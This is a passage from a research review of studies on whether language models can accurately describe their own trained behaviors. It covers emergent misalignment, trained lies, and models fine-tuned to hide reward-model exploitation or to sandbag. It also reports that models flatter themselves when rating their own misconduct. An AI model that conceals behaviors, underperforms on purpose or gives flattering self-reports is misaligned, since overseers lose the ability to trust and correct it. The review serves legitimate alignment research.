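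Each score below is the share of answers that the researchers classified as self-aware. The small adapter has rank 1 and sits on a single layer, so it can only add varying amounts of one vector. For each task, the researchers report the layer that worked best.

| Trained behavior | Model | A question from the test | Small adapter | Large adapters on all layers | Trained steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
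| Taking risky bets | Gemma 2 9B | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Is the code you write vulnerable? | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Eliciting "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Eliciting "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | What word do you want the user to say? Define it. | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

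The small adapter did about as well as the large ones except in the word game, which the researchers consider the most complex of the three. The word game results are still striking because the model's own lines never contain the secret word.

Bozoukov and colleagues give no scores for the models before fine-tuning. (The row labeled "Baseline" in one comparison repeats the small-adapter scores.) Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on the ten-word list and 50% of the time on the choice between risk and safety. Another of their tests partly makes up for the missing scores. When they added a vector learned from insecure code to a model and asked it about risk, only 10% or 11% of its answers counted as self-aware. Models apparently don't call themselves risk-seeking by default, so the score of 1.00 probably reflects the training.

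### One self-picture or several

Bozoukov and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on risky bets and fine-tuning on insecure code both shift a single self-image in the model toward something like "I am reckless". They trained one copy of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on each behavior, then obtained vectors that made each copy describe itself, in three different ways. The nine cosine similarities between risk vectors and code vectors ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, and most were close to zero.

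By itself, this dissimilarity is weak evidence of separate self-descriptions, because Wang and colleagues found that repeated training runs on the same function also produce dissimilar vectors. Bozoukov and colleagues then removed from each vector the part that pointed along a vector for the other behavior, and the self-descriptions hardly changed. But the removal also hardly changed the vectors, since even at a similarity of −0.27, a vector keeps √(1 − 0.27²), or 96%, of its length.

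In the more informative transfer test, risk vectors produced self-aware answers about code only 18% to 22% of the time, and code vectors did even worse on questions about risk. A vector that makes a model report one behavior therefore does little to make it report the other. The researchers suggest that models may be adopting "context-specific" personas instead of developing a unified self-awareness. If the same holds for the trained lie, a model could come to describe itself as hiding its instructions and still describe itself as honest with customers.

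It is unclear how far this extends. A preference for gambling has no obvious connection to writing bad software, but two kinds of lying might overlap much more. Each copy also learned only one behavior, so the study doesn't show how a model would describe itself after learning several.

### Models made harmful and then realigned

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) asked about much more general traits. They fine-tuned the full, mini and nano versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 insecure solutions to coding tasks. Both datasets can cause emergent misalignment, so the models also became harmful on subjects unrelated to trivia or code. The researchers then tried to reverse this by fine-tuning each model again on correct answers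 or secure code. Including the three original versions, they compared 15 models.

To measure behavior, they used 320 prompts that invite harmful replies, such as a request for help with forging a diploma. Each model answered each prompt ten times, GPT-4.1 rated the replies, and only the most harmful of the ten counted. To measure self-assessment, they asked each model in four ways whether it was harmless or harmful. The model chose one of the two words, placed itself on a scale from 0 to 10, and rated how well a statement described it. The fourth method was less direct. They gave the model a rule, for example that harmless agents answer in French and harmful ones in German, followed by an unrelated question, and took the language of its reply as its self-rating.

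The table gives both measures on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Fine-tuning | Full: conduct | Full: self-rating | Mini: conduct | Mini: self-rating | Nano: conduct | Nano: self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Then correct answers | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
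| Insecure code | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Then secure code | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between behavior and self-rating was 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that self-awareness tracks how aligned a model is, and that developers can get useful warnings by asking the models. Part of the correlation comes from the easy contrast between untuned models and badly behaved ones. Among the six realigned models, where a warning would be most useful, the correlation calculated from the table is only about 0.4, though six models are too few for a reliable estimate.

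The full version rated itself more harmful than the smaller two after both kinds of harmful training. After the trivia training, the difference was at most 0.05, and the self-ratings ranked the three models correctly by harmfulness. The ranking was wrong after the code training, because mini was the most harmful model but gave itself the lowest rating. The full version was less harmful than mini but rated itself far more harmful. Nano was also an exception, because secure code slightly raised its scores on both measures instead of lowering them.

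The models differed in training as well as size. The researchers set the learning-rate multiplier, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, to 2 for the full and mini versions and to 0.1 for nano. That might explain why nano changed so little when they tried to realign it. These results don't support the claim that larger models describe themselves more accurately.

### Whether the ratings are self-knowledge

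A model that calls itself harmful may just be giving another bad answer. The trivia data trained models to answer questions wrongly, and the expected answer from an AI assistant asked whether it is harmless or harmful is "harmless". A model that had learned to give wrong answers would therefore answer "harmful", even if it represented nothing about its own conduct. So would a model that had learned to talk like a villain. In both cases, the self-ratings would worsen during the harmful training and improve during realignment.

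Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that calling itself misaligned could be a behavior a model has learned. They still see signs that the models represent their own behavior consistently, because the models' self-descriptions closely match how they act and reverse after realignment. But a model that was only giving wrong or villainous answers would show the same match and reversal.

Some details fit this less flattering explanation. The trivia models rated themselves worst when they had to choose between two words, exactly one of which was wrong, and least badly when they gave a number. When asked openly what they would do without supervision, some answered world domination or complete anarchy, which fits a fictional villain better than a model that gets trivia wrong. Another answer, "Spread misinformation", was closer to the truth. The full code model's answers are harder to explain as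 a habit of answering wrongly, because its training data contained code, but it could still have learned to sound like a villain.

Realignment by training on correct trivia answers offers a partial test because it changed the self-ratings more than the conduct. Averaged over the three model sizes, the conduct score fell from 0.71 to 0.43, less than half of the way back to the level of the untuned models, while the self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14, 80% of the way back. The models' stated intentions improved even more. In hypothetical choices between harmless and harmful options, they picked the harmful one 92% of the time before realignment and 9% after. After training on the secure code, by contrast, conduct and self-ratings recovered by similar proportions.

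The gap doesn't necessarily mean that the realigned trivia models underrated their harmfulness, because the conduct score counts only the worst of ten replies. If each reply is harmful with probability *q*, the chance of at least one harmful reply in ten is

1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰

If the conduct scores are treated as chances of this kind, which is a simplification, 0.71 corresponds to a *q* of about 12% and 0.43 to about 5%. The self-rating of 0.14 would then not be an understatement, but the earlier rating of 0.62 would be a large exaggeration. By either count, the self-ratings changed much more than the conduct did. This would be expected if realignment had taught the models to give normal answers to short questions, including those about themselves. A developer who relied on the ratings would have approved models that still often produced something harmful within ten attempts.

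### Open questions and trained concealment

It is easier for a model to pick "dishonest" over "honest" than to mention lying in reply to a general question, because the first task includes the answer as an option. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to answer trivia questions with confident falsehoods, such as that the capital of Latvia is Paris. They then asked it 100 general questions about its behavior, several times each, and never got a correct description.

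This result seems to conflict with the GPT-4.1 ratings, but both the models and the questions were different. The Qwen model's lying spread to other subjects only under certain system prompts, so without them there may have been less lying for it to report. Kutsyk and Zieliński suspect that models answer general questions about themselves by repeating claims that developers train into assistants, such as that they are helpful and harmless.

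They did get reports after adding another adapter. They first found a direction in the model's activations by comparing its fine-tuning prompts with ordinary ones, then trained the adapter to keep the activations close to this direction while the model completed sentences about what users might find unusual in its replies. An automated judge classified 420 of the 500 answers the model gave with this adapter as general admissions, such as "I tend to say things that are not true". Human raters who checked a sample from several tasks agreed with only about 30% of such classifications.

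The model's activations therefore contained information about the lying that the model didn't report by default. But extracting that information this way doesn't count as behavioral self-awareness, because the researchers supplied the direction and trained the model to talk about itself. The adapter may only have translated that direction into text.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested a model that, unlike the Qwen model, had been trained to conceal its behavior. Its creators had taught it to exploit the biases of the program that scores a model's replies during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Over 100 questions, it reported 2 of its 52 known habits. With an adapter that Shenoy and colleagues had trained on hundreds of other models with known behaviors, it reported 16. It never stated the aim behind these habits, which was to score well.

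However, that adapter often makes models report behaviors they don't have. In a test on two models that other researchers had trained to hide their abilities by underperforming, 33% of the answers described this behavior, but so did 16% of the answers from models with other hidden behaviors.

Models don't always describe themselves reliably, even when the question offers them the answer. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, including whether it had a hidden objective. The model's answers were unreliable both before and after it was fine-tuned to have one. The paper warns that this also undermines lie detectors that rely on a model's answers about itself, because they need the model to know the truth.

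When a model trained to conceal a behavior denies having it, the model may have formed no usable description of what it does, or it may have one and be withholding it. If an adapter produces a correct report, the information was available somewhere in the network, but either explanation could still be true.

### Size and the place where training stores a behavior

According to Shenoy and colleagues, the first study suggested that self-knowledge grows with model size. They found no such growth when they tested models without an adapter. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters all described their trained behavior less than 10% of the time. When they trained a separate adapter for self-description at each size, the rate was 38% in the smallest model and 77% in the largest.

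A bigger model did better in Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, had to choose between washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other attributes. Each character had a random hidden weight *p*ᵢ for each attribute, and the correct choice was the option *x* with the higher value of

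*U*(*x*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ · (*x*ᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest possible values of the attribute. Because the weights were random, common sense couldn't supply them, and Samsa might well prefer a noisy machine. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. They compared these answers with the weights that best explained the model's actual choices. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model described its choices perfectly.

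Models of every size learned to make choices that correlated at about 0.9 with the hidden weights, but only the 32-billion-parameter model began to describe its choices accurately. The descriptions from the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models correlated negatively with what the models did, and Atkinson and colleagues can't explain why. In a smaller test with two Gemma 4 models, again only the larger one, with 31 billion parameters, gave accurate descriptions.

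Even the largest Qwen model learned to describe its choices much later than it learned to make them. In a run with better training settings, the correlation after 1,000 steps was 0.82 for its choices but only 0.25 for its descriptions. After 3,000 steps, these had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included a description.

To find out what had changed, the researchers switched off the adapter layer by layer. The later version of the model depended on layers five or six places closer to the input than before. They propose that a model can describe a preference only if training stores it early enough in the network for the later layers, which can already turn information into words, to use it. They tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model, which had failed to describe its choices when they trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, its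 descriptions became markedly more accurate. Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from where training stores a behavior, which a developer can change without enlarging the model.

The preferences belonged to characters, so these weren't quite descriptions of the model itself. The characters' names linked the questions to the training examples, as "City 50337" did. If the same delay occurs with trained lies, a developer who asks too early could get no report from a model that would describe the lie correctly after more training.

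## Whether a model's self-description is about that model

A model's claim that it rarely lies may be based on information about that model, or only on information about AI assistants in general. If the model is typical, both lead to the same correct answer. They lead to different answers for an unusual model, such as one trained to deny having a system prompt, which is when a developer most needs the answer to be about that model.

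### Four possible sources

A model can describe itself correctly through privileged access, drawing on internal states that an outside observer reading the same text couldn't see. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains the term with hunger, which people can notice in themselves without observing their own behavior. The model could also rely on something it inferred from its training examples, as when a model fine-tuned on gambles says it prefers risk. Where the model is typical of AI assistants, general knowledge about them would be enough. The prompt might also contain a record of the model's behavior, such as its earlier replies or a table of test results, which any reader could use.

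Researchers disagree about whether inference from training counts as privileged access. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, exclude it by counting a model's report of a fact as introspection only if a stronger model with the same training data would fail to report that fact. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, holds that models describing a trained preference for risk must be using privileged access to their own internals. Inference from training data and access to internals can give different answers. For example, some models trained on a coin with 80% heads predicted heads about 97% of the time, so inference from the data would give an answer of 80%, while access to their own predictions would give 97%.

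Each pair of sources calls for a different test:

| Possible sources | Test | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged access or inference from training | Find a case where the model's behavior differs from its training data | A description that matches the behavior favors access; one that matches the data favors inference |
| Privileged access or general knowledge | Ask the same question about AI assistants in general | A more accurate answer about itself favors access |
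| Privileged access or a record in the prompt | Give the record to another model | Equal accuracy favors the record |
| Inference from training or general knowledge | Train copies toward different random traits | Descriptions that differ in the right way favor inference |
| Inference from training or a record in the prompt | Ask again in a conversation without the record | Accuracy that survives favors inference |
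| General knowledge or a record in the prompt | Substitute another model's record | An answer that changes to fit the new record favors the record |

A study of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, shows why such tests matter. An earlier experiment had found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own temperature. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) reports that other models given the same prompt and sentence could also infer the temperature, and that the model that wrote the sentence had no advantage. The evidence was in the style of the sentence, which every model had in its prompt.

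### Nine evaluations and a question about AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar, in *Strangers to Themselves*, applied several of these tests to twelve model entries. Six were small or mid-size models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without written reasoning. Seven of the nine evaluations covered demographic bias, factual accuracy, sycophancy, reward hacking, lying under pressure, misuse of tools under pressure, and severe misconduct such as blackmail. The other two used a simulated airline service desk to measure how often a model broke company policy and how often it passed the customer to a human.

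In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each academic subject, and the user then insists that a different option is right. The model's rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers that it abandons. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict its rates, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates across subjects. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% in every subject. A constant answer can't rank the subjects, so the study scores it as zero. When Llama saw the exact questions, its predictions correlated with its behavior at +0.20. The average rate of the other models, which can be calculated without asking Llama anything, correlated with Llama's behavior at +0.37.

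The generic-subject control keeps the information the same but replaces the question about the model itself with one about how often "a capable AI assistant" would give in. If a model's answer about itself contains anything specific to that model, it should predict the model's behavior better than the generic answer does.

Even a perfect prediction wouldn't correlate at 1, because the measured rates contain sampling error. If a model caves 30% of the time, its rate over 20 questions will typically be off by √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. Suppose the true rates also vary by about 10 points between subjects. Then only half of the variance in the measured rates is real, and the noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect predictor could expect, is

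√(10² / (10² + 10²)) ≈ 0.71

Blandfort and Pawar estimated a ceiling for every combination of model and evaluation, and dropped the combinations whose ceiling was below about 0.71. A correlation of 0.20 would be 28% of a ceiling of 0.71.

They chose the settings for each method on separate data and scored the test set once. The table gives the results for all fifteen methods, averaged over models and evaluations.

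| Information available | Method | Mean correlation | Median share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | Model states its own rate | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| | Same question about AI agents in general | +0.16 | 0.16 |
| | Model says which of two values it would put first | +0.09 | 0.04 |
| | Model picks the situation in which it is likelier to act | +0.22 | 0.29 |
| Model's measured rates elsewhere in the evaluation | Model predicts its own rate | +0.19 | 0.23 |
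| | Claude Sonnet 4 predicts it from the same history | +0.28 | 0.34 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 predicts it from the history as one text | +0.30 | 0.37 |
| Exact test items | Model predicts its own rate | +0.24 | 0.27 |
| | Same question about AI agents in general | +0.28 | 0.36 |
| | Average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 | 0.47 |
| | Model picks the item on which it is likelier to act | +0.22 | 0.26 |
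| Newly written scenarios | Run the model on scenarios based on the description | +0.14 | 0.10 |
| | Run the model on scenarios based on the exact items | +0.11 | 0.09 |
| Other models only | Average of their measured behavior | +0.53 | 0.69 |
| | Average of their statements about themselves | +0.10 | 0.05 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. When the model was given the exact items, the difference between the question about itself and the generic one was −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to +0.03). Other models' answers about themselves predicted the model's behavior even better, though part of their lead probably comes from averaging, which cancels random errors. Without averaging, the models' predictions correlated almost as strongly with other models' behavior (+0.25) as with their own (+0.27).

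The model had no special advantage in using its own measured history either. Claude Sonnet 4 used that history better than the model did. When six models read one another's histories, on average they predicted their own behavior no better than they predicted the others' behavior.

Even with the generic question, the description of the situation addressed the model as "you", which might have led it to imagine itself. When Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions in the third person and changed only the subject of the final question, the difference between the two subjects was +0.01 without the items and −0.01 with them.

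It is also possible that there was little for a model to know about itself. If all models cave in the same subjects, general knowledge is all anyone needs. The researchers estimated the part of each behavior that is specific to one model as

1 − (*r*_pool / ceiling)²

where *r*_pool is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average behavior of the others. With a correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.8, this would be 44%. The estimates ran from about 4% for factual accuracy, since models mostly find the same subjects hard, to about 97% for breaking airline policy. A null result on accuracy therefore means little. The one on airline policy means more, although there the model saw only how a conversation opened and may have failed because long conversations are hard to forecast.

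The researchers found one small positive result. After they controlled for other models' behavior, the predictions made with the exact items still added +0.12, mainly on demographic bias and sycophancy. They caution that a model could achieve this by reading the items well, without knowing anything about itself.

### A flattering answer, at every scale

Asking models about "you" instead of AI agents in general did change the rates they gave. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general (interval 11 to 19). Showing them the exact items reduced the gap to 9 points. On factual accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves 7 points above the generic agent. This analysis is exploratory because Blandfort and Pawar added it after seeing the test results.

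The flattery was most obvious for misuse of tools under pressure. Every model denied that it would ever do this, and the stated rates were on average 42 points too low. The generic answers were still 35 points too low, so changing the subject of the question removed only some of the bias. A model's statement that it would not lie therefore gives a developer very little evidence about its behavior, even if nobody trained it to conceal anything.

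Scale made no detectable difference. On the four evaluations suitable for comparing the groups, the frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which is too wide to exclude a small gain. Across all twelve entries, accuracy on exam questions correlated at +0.48 with accuracy of self-report. This isn't statistically significant, but it could turn into a real trend with more models. With the exact items, frontier models predicted the behavior of smaller models about as well as their own. Any improvement seems to have been in predicting AI assistants generally.

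### Predicting one's own next answer

Binder and colleagues got a more favorable result for a much narrower kind of self-knowledge. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its reply would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would reply "Fuji" should answer "u". They checked the answer by running the original prompt separately, and they didn't let the model write out any reasoning.

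Before fine-tuning, models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on questions about its own replies, drawn from 30,000 examples, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same kind of data about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. General ability can't explain why each model predicted itself better than the other model did. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35%. GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage in predicting itself.

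Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without further training on questions about itself. Where its replies had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorized facts about its old replies, its predictions should have matched the old behavior more often than the new.

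One proposed explanation is that the model simulates itself: it works out its reply internally and then reads off the property it was asked about, such as the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long replies, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write. The model's advantage in predicting its own behavior also disappeared for sycophancy, which may be relevant. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would give in to a user, and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same about Llama.

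*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a different explanation. A model may predict itself better than another model does because the two had different training data or learn in different ways. The second model is then a poor comparison, and its failure doesn't show that the first one introspects. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the paper's experiments compared models' judgments about language with the probabilities they assign to sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments did.

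Even if self-simulation is genuine, it may be of little use for detecting a disposition, such as how often a model lies. Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on four models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its next reply rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its self-reports about behavior across situations barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. The other three models showed the same pattern.

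### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey tested whether a Claude model had access to its internal states by changing those states directly. He added a steering vector for a concept such as "dust" to the model's activations, told the model that researchers might inject a "thought", and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to report the injection and then name the right concept. Because the report had to come first, the model couldn't have based it on seeing the concept in its own output.

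At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward "yes" can't explain the result. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but among the other models tested, success didn't closely follow capability. Base models did no better than chance, and changes in post-training sometimes made a large difference.

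In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations before that point, it tended to say the word was intentional and give a reason. Its answer about intent apparently depended on those earlier activations, even though the reason it gave was false.

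Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the injection test may measure only whether a model detects something unusual. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activations grew too large would pass the test without monitoring anything as its own state. They added trials in which the prompt pushed a model toward a concept without any injection. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials, even when instructed to distinguish the two. The Claude models might have done better, but the researchers had no access to their internals. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has since identified internal components that affect whether a model reports an intervention and where it says the intervention occurred. This strengthens the case for a causal link between internal states and reports, which Singh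 and colleagues don't dispute for injections. It is less clear that the link involves a representation of the model's own state.

An injected concept is also present in the activations when the model answers, whereas a tendency to mislead users about refunds may be absent from them if the conversation has nothing to do with refunds.

### Training on one's own record

If models lack a good description of their behavior, developers could try to train one in. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how often each had answered yes to various kinds of questions. All four became better at predicting a measure of their tendency to agree, including on kinds of questions left out of the training.

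But the training also changed how they behaved. Suppose a model caves to users 30% of the time, and its developers train it to say "30%". If the training happens to lower the rate to 20%, the model now gives an accurate description of its former self. Measuring the new rate and training again could change the behavior again. The developers are looking for a fixed point, a model *M* for which

finetune(*M*₀, behavior(*M*)) ≈ *M*

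where *M*₀ is the original model. In other words, training on the record of *M*'s behavior has to produce a model that still behaves like *M*. Gemma's tendency to agree moved by only 0.05 on average and nearly reached such a point in one round. Llama's moved by 0.27.

A fine-tuned model can also seem to know itself better because its behavior has become more like that of other models. On demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's self-report and its behavior rose by 0.22. The correlation between other models' average behavior and Llama's also rose, by 0.13, which leaves a gain of about 0.09 that might be specific to Llama. Training on overall rates didn't help models predict their behavior on specific items, and the improvements varied from one evaluation to another.

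### Why a strongly trained trait might be different

These results seem hard to reconcile with evidence that models call themselves risk-seeking after training on gambles, or harmful after training on bad advice. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also reported randomly chosen preferences that fine-tuning had given them. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports were almost uncorrelated with those preferences, so general knowledge can't explain the fine-tuned models' accuracy.

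The studies conflict partly because they measure different things. Blandfort and Pawar mostly scored whether a model can predict where it misbehaves more and where less. A model that correctly reported giving in 40% of the time, but gave that figure for every subject, would score zero. "I prefer risk" describes an overall level, so a model could get it right without being able to predict which gambles it is most likely to take.

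The size of the trait may matter too. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's answer mixes general knowledge with a weak signal about itself:

stated rate = typical rate + 0.5 × (own rate − typical rate) + error

A model with poor self-knowledge might report only half of any difference in its behavior, with errors of around 20 points. If it differs from a typical assistant by 5 points, its answer moves by 2.5 points, which is lost in the noise. If fine-tuning has raised a behavior from 10% to 90%, its answer moves by 40 points. The same poor self-knowledge would then look like no self-knowledge in one study and like self-awareness in another.

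Fine-tuning may also create the signal. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's rate of some behavior across many situations isn't represented in any single pass through the network, so the model can't draw on it when asked. Narrow fine-tuning may be an exception, because it can add nearly the same vector to the activations on every input. The trait would then be active even when the model is asked about itself. If so, experiments with narrowly trained models overstate what developers could learn by questioning a model whose tendencies came from broad and varied training.

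To separate these explanations, researchers could train copies of one model toward a trait in small steps, from barely different to extreme, and ask each copy about itself and about AI assistants in general. If the signal is weak but always present, the two answers should diverge gradually as the trait grows. Researchers could also train two versions of each copy, one on narrow data and one on data mixed with ordinary dialogues, until the behavior is equally strong in both, to test whether the constant vector matters. The question about assistants in general is essential here because a model made reckless by training might call every AI assistant reckless. Blandfort and Pawar also propose training a simple classifier to predict a model's rates from its activations. If the classifier succeeds where the model's own reports fail, the activations contain information that the model isn't using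 in its reports.

A useful test of self-knowledge about deception would be to train several copies of a model to lie, each about a different topic, and then ask every copy how often it lies about each topic. A copy that had learned only "I mislead people" would give much the same answer for every topic, while one that could report what it had learned would say it lies mostly about its own. Its answers would also match its own behavior better than the behavior of the other copies.

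## How far a narrowly trained deceptive behavior spreads

Breadth, the third step of the argument, predicts that a model trained to deny having a system prompt will have learned to mislead people in general, including customers who ask about refunds. Those customers need the model to be honest, even if it can't describe its own honesty. Most of the relevant experiments measure how a model behaves outside its training topic, so they can't show whether any spread is due to the model's picture of itself.

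### Two readings of the same lies

As with the general liar and the discreet Assistant, denials alone fit both a general reading, "I deceive whenever it helps", and a narrow one, "I deceive only to keep the operator's instructions private". Honest examples do more to distinguish the two if a lie would have been useful in them.

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the general reading starts out 10 times as plausible as the narrow one, perhaps because people in novels and news stories who lie for one convenience usually lie for others. The developers then add three examples in which a lie about something else would have helped, but the Assistant tells the truth. The narrow reading predicts honesty in these cases with probability 1 and the general reading with probability 0.2, so each example multiplies the odds by 0.2:

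10 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08

The odds are now 0.08 to 1, or about 12 to 1 in favor of the narrow reading. But not every honest example has this effect. If a user asks for the capital of France and a lie would gain nothing, both readings predict a truthful answer, so a thousand such examples would leave the odds at 10 to 1.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that training a model to lie may teach it a hardcoded reflex instead of a deceptive strategy, in which case it would learn neither reading. A weak model might learn only that certain words follow certain questions, which wouldn't affect its answers about refunds. A stronger model could recognize the denials as lies. If it were trained only on denials, it would then favor the general reading at 10 to 1, so its greater ability would make the trait broader.

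When the three honest examples are added, the same ability makes the trait narrower, because the model can infer that a lie would have helped and that the Assistant didn't tell one. For a model that extracted only a fifth of this evidence, the odds would be 10 × 0.2^0.6, or about 3.8 to 1, in favor of the general reading. Whether a more capable model generalizes more widely therefore depends on what else is in its training data.

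### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the assistant did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. A control model trained on secure answers to the same requests did none of this, so training on code was not enough to cause it.

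After fine-tuning, about 20% of the model's answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned, up from none before. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the researchers picked these eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behavior. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Giving users flawed code without a warning is a form of deception, and Schreiber and Goldstein's replication with GPT-4o suggests that the model learned it as one. Deception rose by 23.1 percentage points over the original model, the largest increase in their six evaluations. False answers to factual questions had the next largest increase, at 19.5 points. This is fairly direct evidence that one kind of deception can spread to others, but the training data gave no benign reason for a coding assistant to hide flaws from its user, so the model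 could easily have inferred malice.

Training data other than code can produce the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples per field. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers in the same fields did not. After training on wrong car advice, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

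The OpenAI researchers got the same kind of result with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, so it gives a model much less information than a written example does. From this they infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. In the illustration, this corresponds to high starting odds for the general reading.

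Edward Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment in smaller open-weight models trained on bad advice. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models, mainly at 32 billion parameters, on that group's medical data, which pairs harmful advice with a matched set of good advice. The resulting misalignment was "low in rate" but "broad in content", so a small model can acquire a broad trait that it rarely shows.

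### A character the model already had

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a few active features from a large set. Theirs had 2.1 million features, each corresponding to a direction in activation space. The team picked 1,000 features that had become more active in the misaligned models, then added each one to the original GPT-4o's activations to see what it did.

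Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment, and the strongest was what the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. It was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. References to a persona, such as a "bad boy persona", also appeared in some of the reasoning models' chains of thought.

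This supports the account by Marks and colleagues, in which training examples are evidence about which character the Assistant is. It also fits the finding that narrow fine-tuning can work like adding one constant vector. However, the researchers selected features for their effect on malicious answers, so they were likely to find a malicious character. A model that tells convenient lies that aren't meant to harm anyone might depend on quite different features.

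Data that is neither deceptive nor harmful can also make a model adopt a character. In another 2025 study, Betley and colleagues trained a model to give birds their archaic names, and it began to act as though it were living in the 19th century. Someone who uses those names is more likely to be from that period, and a training set of only bird names would contain no evidence that the speaker is modern in other respects.

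The associations a model will act on are hard to predict. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and this too produced emergent misalignment, whereas training it to express popular tastes did not. They suggest that the model associates the odd answers with malign intent, although a human reader probably wouldn't.

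Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested an association that seemed much easier to predict. He trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name sports teams from coastal US states as its favorites and another to name teams from the South, with just under 100 examples each. He expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative, and registered nine questions in advance to test this.

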